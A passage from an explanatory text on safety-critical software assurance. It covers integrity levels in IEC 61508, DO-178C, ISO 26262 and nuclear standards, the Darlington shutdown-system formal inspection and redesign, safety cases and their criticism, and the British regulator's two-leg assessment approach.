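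The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still the latest published. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition's first part, extends the rules on independence to routine checking and final validation as well as assessment. It also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that a component has achieved, which is a grade for how well the component's developers guarded against systematic failure. The new edition should appear in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

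### Aircraft

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, dates from 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows other ways of showing compliance, but *Software Certification in Nuclear I&C Components* (Guerra, Hinde and Phillips, 2022) found that in practice manufacturers use only DO-178C. The standard assigns software to one of five levels according to how its failure would affect the aircraft. Each level has a list of objectives, some of which require checking by someone other than the person who did the work.

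| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every statement, every decision, and every condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every statement and every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

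Structural coverage measures how much of the program the tests have exercised. Suppose a program closes a valve if the pressure is high and the pump is running. A single test with both conditions true executes the statement that closes the valve, which is enough for level C. Level B also requires a test in which the valve stays open. Level A requires the tester to show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the pressure high, and one with only the pump running.

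A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests at level A. Exhaustive testing of the control program with 36 yes-or-no conditions would take 69 billion tests, but the program could pass level A with as few as 37. This makes the requirement practical, but the tests sample very little of the program's behaviour.

Tests can achieve full coverage and still miss a fault such as the overflow in the earlier trip program, which summed nine readings. The program's decision has only one condition, whether the average exceeds 3,500. The test that started from a steady pressure of 2,000 executed the calculation and produced both outcomes, so that part of the program would have had full coverage even under the level A rules. DO-178C also requires other checks, including a review of the code for arithmetic overflow.

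Levels A and B differ by only two objectives. Level A mainly requires stricter coverage and 12 more independent checks, so most of the extra effort goes into checking the same work more thoroughly.

### Cars

Carmakers use ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018. They grade each way a function could go wrong in each driving situation on three scales. Severity (S1 to S3) measures how badly people could be hurt, exposure (E1 to E4) how often the situation arises, and controllability (C1 to C3) how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm. A table in the standard converts the three grades into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to the strictest, D. If the grades add up to 10, the result is ASIL D; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower totals, the carmaker's ordinary quality management is enough.

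Suppose a fault makes a car brake hard without warning on a motorway. People could die (S3), cars are often on motorways (E4), and the driver behind can do little (C3), so the function needs ASIL D. If the fault could occur only in a rare situation graded E2, the grades would add up to 8 and the function would need only ASIL B. Exposure therefore affects the required level much as demand frequency does in the pressure vessel example, but it is graded in coarse steps that are not derived from a tolerable accident rate.

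At ASIL D, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than 10⁻⁸ per hour for random hardware failures that would violate the safety goal. It sets no such target for software and only prescribes methods. It also allows a carmaker to meet an ASIL D requirement with two ASIL B elements if they are sufficiently independent. This resembles the combining of weaker systems that the nuclear regulators forbid, but the carmaker must justify the independence and still check the combination to level D.

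### Reactors

Nuclear engineers put functions into categories, then put the systems that perform them into classes. IEC 61226, the usual standard for this, has categories A, B and C. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software matches category A to what it calls safety systems, such as reactor shutdown, and categories B and C to less critical "safety-related" systems. Software for category A must follow IEC 60880 (second edition, 2006), a strict nuclear standard. Software for categories B and C follows separate chapters of IEC 62138.

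Regulators don't all use the same editions. In the task force's list for 2026, Belgium uses the 2005 edition of IEC 61226 and Germany uses a version from 2022. Belgium and Sweden don't make any of these standards compulsory. The licensee chooses the standards for each project and must justify the choice.

The class depends mainly on what the function is for and what would happen if it failed, because software failures are hard to predict. A function can therefore be in a high class without needing a very low probability of failure on demand (pfd), the other part of its integrity level. For example, the task force describes a radiation detector that seals the reactor building as a last resort if the main protection system has missed a coolant leak. Its role puts it in the top class, but its required pfd is only between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. The task force accepts that some requirements of IEC 60880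 can be relaxed in such cases.

Relaxing software requirements based on reliability targets alone can also lead to perverse results. A complicated control system might receive a stricter target than the simple protection system behind it, and its software would then have to be developed to a higher standard than the software that shuts down the reactor. The task force recommends giving control systems modest targets and relying on the simpler protection system for the risk reduction. If one computer performs several functions, the strictest target applies to all its software unless the licensee can show that the less important functions cannot disturb the more important ones.

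The integrity level must extend to supporting software. A program that supplies the pressure limit at which a reactor trips needs at least the same class as the trip system, because a wrong limit could prevent a trip even if the trip program is perfect. The licensee can avoid this requirement by checking the limit independently with a different method, or by showing that the supporting program cannot corrupt the limit.

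### Do the methods deliver the target?

If a developer says that a program is reliable enough for SIL 3 because the team followed the methods for SIL 3, the argument has three steps:

1. The listed methods prevent faults or find them.
2. Using more of them, more rigorously, leaves fewer faults.
3. A system built with the methods for level N therefore meets the failure target for level N.

There is some evidence for the first two. In *Taking Software Seriously*, Ladkin (2005) reports that he and three colleagues agreed that good practice left fewer than one defect per 1,000 lines of delivered code. Praxis, a British company that specialised in mathematically rigorous development, recorded 0.22 defects per 1,000 lines in a 27,000-line system that helps helicopters land on ships, and 0.04 in a 100,000-line security project for smart cards. That is about six defects in the first system and four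 in the second. These projects come from one company, there was no comparison group, and the counts exclude undiscovered defects, but the differences are large enough to make it plausible that the methods helped.

The third step does not follow from the first two. They show only that one program is likely to have fewer faults than another, whereas the conclusion is a figure for how often a program fails. The number of faults does not determine that figure. A program with a single fault that affects one demand in 20 has a pfd of 0.05, which is good enough only for SIL 1. A program with six faults that each affect one demand in a million, with no overlap, has a pfd of 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is better than SIL 4 requires.

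Inferring a program's failure rate from the methods used to build it would require measuring the failure rates of many programs built to each level. This is possible at SIL 1, where a few hundred tests per program are enough. At the strict end of SIL 4, each program would need about 460,000 realistic tests without a failure. The evidence is therefore hardest to obtain at the levels where the inference matters most. A developer who can run that many tests on a new program hardly needs the inference, because the tests support the failure rate directly.

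Ladkin argues that nobody has shown a reliable correlation between following a development process model and product quality. His example is the Capability Maturity Model, which grades how well an organisation manages its software projects, so the criticism does not fully apply to the technical methods in IEC 61508. He accepts that mathematical methods eliminate whole classes of errors, but he does not think any approach can support claims of extremely low failure rates, and he advises developers to stop making such claims.

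#### Levels mistaken for properties of components

A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor through the computer to the valve, although sellers and buyers often speak of a "SIL 2 sensor". If any of these components fails, the function fails, so their failure probabilities roughly add up. If each has a pfd of 0.004, well within the SIL 2 band, the total is about 0.012, which is only SIL 1. Software makes this worse, because a component that is reliable in one plant may receive inputs in another that expose a fault. It would be less misleading to speak of a component's systematic capability, as the draft third edition of IEC 61508 encourages.

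#### Conformity in place of judgement

A team can also focus so much on meeting the objectives that it stops asking whether the system is safe. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software tries to prevent this by requiring the licensee to decide for itself how much checking the system needs, regardless of the graded requirements.

The methods cannot help if the level is wrong. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after faulty sensor readings led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had underestimated how dangerous this would be, partly because it expected pilots to react faster than they did. The software did what its specification required, so testing the code more thoroughly against that specification would not have revealed the mistake.

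#### The case for keeping levels

Airliners have carried software developed to DO-178C and its predecessors for decades, and coding mistakes have very rarely caused dangerous failures. This record is good evidence that aviation safety works as a whole, but it can't show how much integrity levels contribute, because aviation also relies on back-up systems, trained pilots and thorough accident investigations. Nor can it confirm that software meets the strictest targets. If one version of a program flew for 100 million hours without a dangerous failure, this would support a failure rate of at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at 95% confidence, which is about 30 times the 10⁻⁹ required for flight controls.

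A better defence of integrity levels is that they direct effort to where failure would be most dangerous. Regulators have few software specialists and developers have limited budgets, so neither should spend as much on a cabin light as on the flight controls. This argument relies on only the first two steps of the inference. If more rigorous methods tend to produce better software, it makes sense to use them on the most dangerous functions, even if nobody knows the resulting failure rate.

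Levels also give companies a common language. An aircraft manufacturer can order a component at level B, and the supplier knows what work to do and what records to deliver. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) acknowledge long-standing reservations about SILs but still think comparable standards could make the safety work of frontier AI developers clearer.

In aviation, the third step matters less than its critics sometimes suggest, because the industry assigns no failure rate to software. But the industry still has to decide whether an aircraft meets its numerical targets, and leaving software out of the calculation in effect means assuming that it will not fail. Nuclear regulators who do use numbers are open about where they come from. The task force says that reliability estimates usually rest on expert judgement, informed by operating experience and good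 engineering practice, and it recommends statistical testing where practicable. In its example of a four-level scheme, the top level stands for a pfd of 10⁻⁴, so even a developer who follows the strictest methods cannot claim a figure beyond the claim limit. This is a reasonable use of levels, because the methods inform expert judgement within a fixed limit.

### What a SIL certificate is worth

Much safety equipment now comes from ordinary industrial suppliers, and a power station may want to buy a pressure sensor or relay that contains a small program. The manufacturer usually regards the code as valuable intellectual property and has little reason to show it to a customer who wants only a few devices. It may be willing to show the code once to a certification company and then present the resulting SIL certificate to every buyer. IEC does not certify products and accepts no responsibility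 for the companies that do, although national bodies accredit many of those companies.

Guerra and colleagues at the safety consultancy Adelard compared how the nuclear industries of six countries and three other industries treat such certificates. None of these industries accepted a certificate without some further review, but they disagreed about what it could be used for.

In France, a certificate can replace much of the assessment of a simple device. A SIL 1 certificate is enough for the lowest of three safety classes, and the highest needs SIL 3. The certificate must cover the exact version of the device, and the buyer must still audit the designer. In Finland, a certificate and its safety manual, which sets out the conditions for using the device, are usually enough for less critical equipment. For safety-critical uses, the operator also assesses the supplier's quality management.

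British operators use a questionnaire called Emphasis, derived from IEC 61508, to examine how the manufacturer developed the device. They ask more questions when they need a higher SIL. A certificate can help to answer them, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. In Canada, a certificate can also support an assessment but cannot replace it, because some requirements depend on the particular plant, such as an analysis of what would happen there if the device failed.

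American nuclear operators can use a commercial product if they, the manufacturer or a third party show that it is as good as one made for nuclear use. They must also show that the product is dependable, normally by examining its design, development, testing and past use. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, proposed that a SIL certificate and safety manual should be enough to show dependability. Representatives of the nuclear industry would regularly observe the bodies that accredit the certifiers, rather than audit each manufacturer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a guide to endorse the proposal in October 2022, according to its *10th WGDIC Meeting* update. The buyer still has to check that the product performs as required and can withstand conditions in the plant.

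Certifiers can base a certificate on how the manufacturer developed the product or on its record in service. The International Atomic Energy Agency prefers certificates based on development for nuclear use, and the French rules for simple devices exclude those based on service records. A certificate based on service records would be more useful to the Swedish plant whose engineers Guerra and colleagues consulted, because operating experience is the most important part of the plant's own assessment. A service record is better evidence of how a device behaves, but only under the conditions in which others have used it. A review of development can uncover faults that those conditions never triggered. The Swedish plants do not rely on either kind of certificate alone, and some first install a device where safety does not depend on it to build their own service record.

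British oil and gas companies expect new safety devices to have a certificate, but they also assess how each device fits into the plant. Most of their certified devices are for SIL 1, some for SIL 2, and very few for SIL 3. American aviation has no separate certificate for an ordinary component. The authority approves the whole aircraft, and suppliers pass their evidence up the chain to the manufacturer. A manufacturer that puts the same component in a new aircraft generally has to show compliance with DO-178C from the beginning. The authority makes an exception for software it has accepted as reusable, but the supplier must state which objectives its evidence meets, and the next manufacturer must complete the remaining work and observe any restrictions on use.

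## Inspection and proof: the Darlington shutdown systems

If nobody can test every input, and following strict methods does not show that a program is reliable enough, a regulator can have someone examine the code itself. The most thorough way to do this is formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Canadian engineers first used it on a large scale at the Darlington nuclear station, east of Toronto, after a dispute over the shutdown software threatened to keep a finished plant idle.

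### A finished plant without a licence

Each of Darlington's four reactors has two independent shutdown systems. One drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core. The other injects a solution of gadolinium, which also absorbs neutrons, into the heavy water around the fuel channels. In 1982 the utility, Ontario Hydro, asked whether computers could make the whole decision to shut down. The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had no objection in principle but wanted the system kept as simple as earlier ones. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with both sides. Ontario Hydro expected computers to save about a million Canadian dollars and make late design changes easier. It and the reactor's designer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), went ahead before the feasibility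 study was complete.

In 1985 the regulator found that the developers had begun coding before they issued the specification and were not always following their own plan. By 1987 its reviewers could not tell from the documents whether the program met its requirements, which the developers had written in English and informal pseudocode. The regulator hired David Parnas, a computer scientist then at Queen's University in Ontario. He judged the software inadequate for safety-critical use and recommended restructuring it, documenting it again and testing it with random inputs. Late in 1988, Ontario Hydro's internal review found that the software did not meet its original design standards.

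Ontario Hydro still refused to rewrite the code. Its engineers had modelled it on the hardware of an earlier station and tested it extensively without finding a safety problem. They thought a rewrite would be more dangerous than leaving it alone, which was a reasonable concern because a rewritten program loses the test record of the old one. But each month of delay cost the utility about C$20 million in interest, and the specialised equipment for a hardware system would have taken a year to obtain. In January 1989 Parnas proposed a mathematical inspection of the existing code, and the two sides agreed on a procedure in May.

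### How the inspection worked

Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, describe the procedure. Wassyng had worked on the inspection as a consultant. The engineers took four steps for each shutdown system:

1. One team wrote the required behaviour as mathematical tables, using the existing requirements and design documents and the knowledge of reactor experts.
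2. A second team wrote a table for each subprogram in the code, showing how its outputs depend on its inputs.
3. A third team, independent of the second, compared the two sets of tables and investigated whether each mathematical difference changed what the system would do.
4. The engineers presented the results to the regulator at a meeting chaired by an independent consultant.

The tables from the second step contain no intermediate variables. Suppose a subprogram sets *a* to *x* + 10, then *b* to 2*a*, then *y* to *b* − 20. Its table contains only *y* = 2*x*, which is much easier to compare with a requirement. Asmis, who directed the regulator's work on the software, considers this method more dependable than reading code line by line. Parnas (1994) argues in *Inspection of safety-critical software using program-function tables* that inspectors need such a systematic procedure to be confident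 they have considered every case.

The regulator's reviewer, Richard Taylor, checked Ontario Hydro's comparisons by redoing many of the proofs himself, and he questioned the utility whenever his results differed.

### A small trip table

Suppose a sensor sends a reading between 0 and 4,095, and the program must turn on a trip signal when the reading is too low. The table below takes its limits from one used in the 1989 inspection but is simplified to cover one sensor. *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods* (Wassyng and Lawford, 2003) reproduces the original table.

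| Reading | Trip signal |
|---|---|
| Below 2,745 | On |
| 2,745 to 2,795 | No change |
| Above 2,795 | Off |

The middle band stops the signal from flickering when a noisy reading hovers near the limit.

A proper table must be complete, meaning that at least one row applies in every possible case, and disjoint, meaning that no two rows ever apply at once. Here the rows cover 2,745, 51 and 1,300 readings, which add up to all 4,096, and no reading is in two rows. An English requirement to "trip below 2,745 and reset above 2,795" would be incomplete, because it leaves out the 51 readings in between. If the first row covered "2,745 or below", the table would not be disjoint, because a reading of exactly 2,745 would have two conflicting results.

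Now suppose the programmer forgot the middle band, and the code turns the signal on below 2,745 and off otherwise. To compare the code with the requirement, the inspectors divide the cases until each has a single answer:

| Reading | Signal before | Required signal | Signal from the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2,745 | On or off | On | On |
| 2,745 to 2,795 | On | On | **Off** |
| 2,745 to 2,795 | Off | Off | Off |
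| Above 2,795 | On or off | Off | Off |

The fault is in the second row, where the code cancels a trip too early. The four rows cover all 8,192 combinations of reading and previous signal. A tester who tried all 4,096 readings but reset the signal to "off" before each test would have missed the fault.

The real tables were much longer. In *Parnas Tables*, Kelly, an Ontario Hydro engineer who worked on the inspection, describes a subprogram with 34 executable lines whose tables filled about 21 pages. Kelly recalls 60 to 70 hours of work a week for a year. The engineers did the analysis by hand and used a spreadsheet program only to produce the tables.

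### What the inspection found and cost

The formal inspection of the first shutdown system began in August 1989. When it ended in November, the regulator allowed the station to run at 1% of full power. The inspection of the second system ended in February 1990, and the regulator then licensed the station for full power.

Those involved disagree about how much the inspection achieved. Parnas told Craigen and colleagues that the inspection had found a major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documents, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Dominic Chan of AECL, who led the work on the requirements tables, recalled no major discrepancies and thought the proofs did little except convince the regulator. Kelly sees no increase in safety. Craigen and colleagues, who had the participants review their draft, conclude that the engineers found discrepancies and changed the code in the few cases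 that affected safety. Their account is good evidence that the inspection caught mistakes that extensive testing had missed, but it doesn't describe the mistakes in enough detail to show how dangerous they were.

Ontario Hydro also hired Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety. A separate analysis traced the code backwards from dangerous outcomes to any instructions that could cause them. It found no error that could create a hazard, but it led the engineers to make 42 changes.

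Craigen and colleagues estimate that the inspection took 35 person-years. Verification accounted for a quarter of the C$16 million cost of the shutdown computers, or about C$4 million. Kelly gives much higher estimates. One is more than C$18 million, based on 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at C$100 an hour, and another exceeds C$30 million. Interest on the idle plant was C$20 million a month, so even C$30 million would have covered only six weeks of it. Craigen and colleagues estimate that the software problems delayed the licence by at least two or three months, and perhaps a year. Even a two-month delay would have cost 40 times what Ontario Hydro had hoped to save by using computers. Parnas noted, however, that vibration and faulty bearings also delayed the station.

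In a letter of 23 February 1990, the regulator accepted the software for the present but called it unsuitable in the longer term, so Ontario Hydro would have to redesign it. Ontario Hydro first had to agree with the regulator on a standard for the new software, and it had until 30 April to propose a programme for doing so. *Regulatory perspectives on software for nuclear applications* (Lojk and Zeng, 2010), written by staff of the regulator's successor, describes the rewrite as "a condition of full approval".

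According to Wassyng and colleagues, the licence lasted for a set number of years and allowed no changes to the shutdown systems. The regulator believed it could not judge the safety of any change without repeating the whole inspection. Kelly objects that Ontario Hydro had to replace software it had just spent a fortune proving correct. But the decisions to license the software and to replace it are consistent, because correct software can still be too tangled for anyone to change safely.

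Ontario Hydro and AECL also complained that the regulator had changed the rules during the design. Lojk and Zeng partly support this complaint, concluding that a regulator should take part from an early stage. They also found existing standards too vague. Even the 2006 edition of IEC 60880, the strict nuclear software standard, tells programmers to avoid "tricks" without defining them.

### The redesign

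During the 1990s, Ontario Hydro and AECL redesigned both shutdown systems and planned the verification from the beginning. The first system's trip computer had 84 inputs and 27 outputs, and its program had 60 modules and about 40,000 lines, including comments (Lawford and Wassyng, 2012, *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*).

The designers listed the changes that future engineers were likely to make and, where possible, confined each to a single module. Parnas had wanted this approach, called information hiding, from the start. The designers also defined constants as ranges, so that engineers could later choose another value within the range without a new proof.

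The engineers also had to change the tables, because the reactor experts, who were best able to say whether the requirements were right, had found the 1989 versions almost unreadable. Wassyng and Lawford report that the experts accepted the tables after the engineers removed most of the special symbols, added phrases in ordinary language with exact definitions, and rotated the tables to read from left to right.

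#### The four-variable model

A requirement concerns physical quantities, such as a temperature in the reactor, but a program handles only numbers. The engineers connected the two with a model by Parnas and his colleague Madey, which has four sets of variables:

- Monitored variables are the physical quantities that the system measures.
- Inputs are the numbers that the software receives.
- Outputs are the numbers that the software produces.
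- Controlled variables are the physical quantities that the system changes.

The function REQ describes how the controlled variables must depend on the monitored ones. IN describes how the sensors turn physical quantities into inputs, SOF how the software turns inputs into outputs, and OUT how the output devices act on the plant. The system is correct if

REQ = OUT ∘ SOF ∘ IN

where the functions on the right apply in order from right to left. In other words, measuring, computing and acting must together have the required effect. In practice the two sides have to match only within stated tolerances, because no sensor is exact and no computer responds instantly.

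For example, the cooling system may be at 500.3 kelvin. A sensor turns this into 3.4 volts, and a converter turns the voltage into the number 2,785. One small module of the program turns 2,785 back into 500 kelvin for the other modules. The engineers could therefore verify the conversion separately and compare the rest of the program directly with requirements stated in kelvin. If an engineer fits a different sensor, only the conversion needs to change.

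#### Proof in smaller steps

The 1989 inspection had worked back from the code almost to the requirements in one step. For the redesign, the engineers first compared the design with the requirements and then the code with the design. They also divided the design into more than 200 blocks and verified each one separately.

For roughly 70% of the blocks, the engineers used the theorem prover PVS, a program that helps construct mathematical proofs and checks every step. Tools extracted the tables from the project's ordinary word-processor documents and turned them into statements for PVS to prove. The engineers could rerun these proofs overnight after any change, and a failed proof showed where the change had altered the behaviour. The other blocks involved timing or the order in which parts of the program ran, so the engineers verified them with careful manual arguments.

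The regulator agreed in principle to the development process and then checked samples of the work. Wassyng and colleagues explain that, after the developers had finished, its staff chose a "slice" through the product and followed it through in detail. The developers could not predict the slice, so they could not prepare it more carefully than the rest. This is practical for a regulator with few specialists, but a sound slice is evidence about the rest only if the whole team worked to the same standard.

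#### The cost of proving software afterwards

Lawford and Wassyng believe that any formal method would have been difficult and expensive to apply in 1989, because the developers had not written the software with verification in mind. The redesign made verification easier. For example, each subprogram read all its inputs first, then did its calculations, then set its outputs. Without this rule, a value such as a timer could change halfway through a calculation, and some blocks might have been impossible to verify. Parnas also thought that rewriting the original code would have shortened its verification.

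Both had a stake in the methods they recommend, and Lawford and Wassyng don't say how much effort the redesign took, so it can't be compared with the 35 person-years spent on the inspection. Their explanation is still convincing. The inspectors had to work out afterwards what each piece of code was for, which its designers could have recorded at the time, and they had to invent the procedure as they went. Later projects could avoid both kinds of extra work. Craigen and colleagues add that automated tools would have saved much of the manual work.

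### What proof leaves open

Proof is a form of verification, so it cannot show that the requirements are right. The trip table above would be complete and disjoint even if the safe limit for the sensor were really 2,900. The redesign had at least one such problem. According to Wassyng and Lawford, nobody had recorded the reasons for some decisions made 15 to 20 years earlier, so the engineers included a requirement that later turned out to be problematic.

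Mathematical requirements can also be ambiguous. The requirements for the redesign stated how often the program had to recalculate results that depended directly on a sensor, but not how often it had to recalculate results that depended on the sensor only through another calculation. One group of engineers concluded that any delay was acceptable for these indirect results, while another insisted that the sensor's time limit applied. Both groups appealed to the precision of the mathematics, and the designers produced something very different from what the verifiers expected.

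#### Faulty tools

A mistake in a theorem prover could make it accept a false proof. Standards therefore often require tool qualification, which means showing that a tool is trustworthy enough for its task. If a fault in the tool could by itself let an error in the software go undetected, the tool may have to meet the same standard as the software. A theorem prover is a large program, and it may be impossible to show that it meets that standard.

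At Darlington the engineers repeated every tool-based check by hand in case a fault in the tool had hidden an error. Lawford and Wassyng recommend using two different tools instead, so that if a fault in one hides an error, the other will probably reveal it. This should take much less work, but the tools must not share a source of error. If both receive their input from the same faulty translation of the tables, they can produce the same wrong answer.

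In 1990 the regulator was less strict about compilers, which turn a programmer's text into instructions for the machine. Asmis explains that his staff trusted compilers because of their record in service and relied on testing to check their output. A proof about the programmer's text would not have revealed a compiler fault.

#### Timing, arithmetic and hardware

Kelly complains that the 1989 inspection ignored the compiler, timing, arithmetic and the small operating program, or kernel, in the second shutdown system. The complaint about timing is overstated, because the engineer in charge of the code tables told Craigen and colleagues that the work had helped to identify timing problems. Timing was still the hardest part of the redesign, though. Wassyng and Lawford found that their methods handled logic much better than timing, and they had seen no clearly better method for timing elsewhere.

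Arithmetic can cause trouble because numbers in a computer have a limited size. The earlier trip program, for example, stored the sum of nine readings as a 16-bit number, which could overflow. An inspector who treated the sum as ordinary addition would miss the overflow and find that the code matched its requirement. The proof would expose the error only if the inspector described exactly how 16-bit addition works on the machine.

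A proof that assumes working hardware does not cover hardware faults, such as a memory chip that changes a stored value. The redesign team therefore tried to make the program fail safely. They always put the safe result in the last column of the design tables, which helped programmers structure the code so that a malfunction would be more likely to end in a shutdown.

#### Why testing continued

Lawford and Wassyng say that formal verification should not reduce testing, because a proof is about a model of the system and a test uses the real one. A test on the actual trip computer can expose a compiler fault, a wiring mistake or a slow response that the model leaves out. The engineers kept tests of individual subprograms, of the combined software and of the complete system, as well as random tests based on statistics (Wassyng and Lawford, 2005, *Software tools for safety-critical software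 development*).

Such tests are useful only if someone checks the results. Parnas visited while the original system was running on site, asked to see the results of one test, and found a discrepancy. The staff were checking the results by hand and had fallen several months behind.

Mathematical requirements can reduce the effort this work takes. A tool can generate a test for every cell of a table, and an executable version of the table can act as the oracle. Reactor experts still have to check the table itself, because the oracle would share any mistake in it.

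## Safety cases, independent assessment and diverse back-up

Tests, proofs and records of good practice each give incomplete evidence, so a regulator deciding whether to approve a reactor's shutdown system needs a way to combine them. British regulators ask the operator for a written argument called a safety case, expect people independent of the supplier to check the finished software again, and normally want a second, simpler system that can shut down the reactor if the software fails. They developed much of this approach while licensing Sizewell B, a reactor in Suffolk.

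### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It starts from a claim, such as "the trip system will fail on no more than one demand in 1,000". The evidence might be a log of 4,603 tests without a failure. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim.

The argument is the easiest part to leave out. The log supports the claim at 99% confidence only if the tests resembled real demands, the oracle would have noticed every failure, and the operator installs the same version the testers used. Each of these conditions is a further claim that needs its own evidence. For example, the testers could plant known faults in the program to see whether the oracle catches them. The safety case for a whole plant is a large tree of such claims.

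In Britain, the top-level claim of a safety case has two parts. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official study group, explains that the licensee must first show that the risks are below stated limits. It must then show that it has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce them further, and it may stop only when the cost of another improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The study group found this second part difficult to apply to software. Hardly anyone can estimate how much risk a second round of code inspection removes, whereas an engineer can make that estimate for a second pump.

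The alternative is a fixed rule book, in which a regulator or standards committee decides in advance what developers must do and the applicant shows that it has done it. DO-178C, the airborne software standard, largely works this way. The rule writers have already worked out why following the rules should make a system safe, so the applicant doesn't have to. Fixed rules make approval more predictable and prevent applicants from arguing their way out of tedious but useful checks. But no committee can foresee every design, and a company can obey all the rules and still build something dangerous. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that compliance with the standards of their time was not enough to confirm that a system was fit for purpose.

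Most regulators use some of each. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, does not require licensees to follow the international software standards. But following them greatly helps the safety case, and licensees must justify each departure.

### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, who had advised Ontario Hydro on the Darlington software, published the best-known criticism of this approach in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her main objection is that people who set out to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias. They tend to look for supporting evidence and to interpret doubtful evidence in their favour. Engineers doing a hazard analysis instead start by asking how the system could hurt someone, which directs their attention to the dangerous cases.

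The applicant also writes the case to persuade. It wants a licence, chooses what to include, and knows the system far better than the regulator does. A long, well-organised document can look convincing even if one essential step is weak, and few reviewers have time to check every step.

What Leveson worries about has happened. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the type had flown for more than 30 years. They left many hazards open or unclassified and missed the one that destroyed the aircraft.

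Defenders of safety cases reply that confirmation bias affects anyone who wants an approval, including a team filling in a checklist. They propose having independent people try to break the argument, and making those who wrote it search for evidence against their own claims. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends recording "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and keeping each one in the case with its answer. For the test log above, a defeater might be that nobody has compared the accident simulator with a real accident. If the licensee cannot answer this, it has to find more evidence or claim less.

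These remedies answer the objection in principle, and a licensee can put the kind of thorough hazard analysis Leveson wants at the centre of its case. But the Nimrod project had an independent adviser too, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser endorsed the work without properly reading the reports behind it. Anyone challenging a safety case needs time, expertise, access to the details and the power to hold up the project. Haddon-Cave still recommended reforming safety cases rather than abolishing them.

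### The two-part test

ONR has turned the demand for independent challenge into a specific requirement for software. A licensee that relies on a computer to protect a nuclear plant must make its case in two parts, which ONR calls legs.

The first leg is production excellence, a demonstration that the supplier did good work at every stage from specification to commissioning. The supplier should have followed current standards for safety software, run a modern quality management system and tested every function. People who did not specify or design the system should check it before installation. Once it is on site, people who had no part in specifying, designing or making it should devise a demonstration that it works with the plant. For a reactor's main safety system, ONR gives 12 months as an example of how long the complete system should run on site before engineers begin to commission the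 reactor.

The second leg is independent confidence-building, in which a team independent of the supplier examines the final version of the program, preferably with different methods from the supplier's. The team analyses the code, checks whether the designers followed their own specification and methods, and assesses whether the supplier's tests covered everything they should. For the most important systems, another person, independent of this team, must judge whether its measures are sufficient.

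How much the team must do depends on the importance of the system:

| Class of system | Best claim that ONR normally accepts (pfd) | Examples of independent analysis of the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | 10⁻⁴ | As for class 2, with boundary values, formal inspection and errors that arise while the program runs |
| 2 | 10⁻³ | Design review, with the flow of control and data through the program |
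| 3 | 10⁻² | Design review may be enough |

Suppliers often fall short on the first leg, especially when the product is an ordinary industrial device not developed for nuclear use. The licensee then has to carry out compensating activities that address the specific weakness. If the supplier kept no record of code reviews, for instance, the licensee might commission a new review. General testing would be a poor substitute, because it might not trigger faults that a reviewer would notice.

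ONR does not let a licensee count the same work twice. If a licensee uses a static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, to make up for a supplier's poor checking, the independent team may also use static analysis but should use a different tool. Otherwise the second leg would repeat the first, including any mistakes the tool makes.

The independent team starts after the supplier has finished its own checks and any compensating work, so it should find very little. If it finds many faults, that is evidence that the supplier's process lets faults through. As well as having them corrected, the licensee must go back over the process to look for similar faults elsewhere, then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence. ONR allows strength in one leg to reduce the demands on the other, but both must be sound.

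The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software also requires independent assessment. The assessors must belong to an organisation separate from the supplier and must have had no part in developing, buying or producing the system. The supplier must respond to each problem the assessors document, and the assessors must comment on those responses in their final report. The task force also warns that assessors who are too far removed from the project may lack the information and familiarity they need to find problems.

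Neither leg as a whole produces a number, so an inspector has to judge whether the two together support a claim of 10⁻⁴ or only 10⁻³. Statistical testing, which ONR highly recommends, is the only part of the evidence that gives a figure directly.

### Sizewell B

Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station* describes the station's primary protection system as the first in Britain to use software. The system can shut down the reactor for any of 16 reasons. Some, such as low pressure, are simple readings, but others require the system to calculate, for example, how close the coolant is to boiling in a way that would leave the fuel uncooled.

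A separate secondary system uses no computers. In June 1989, an energy minister told the British Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary system against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) reports that each system has four channels and acts when two of them agree.

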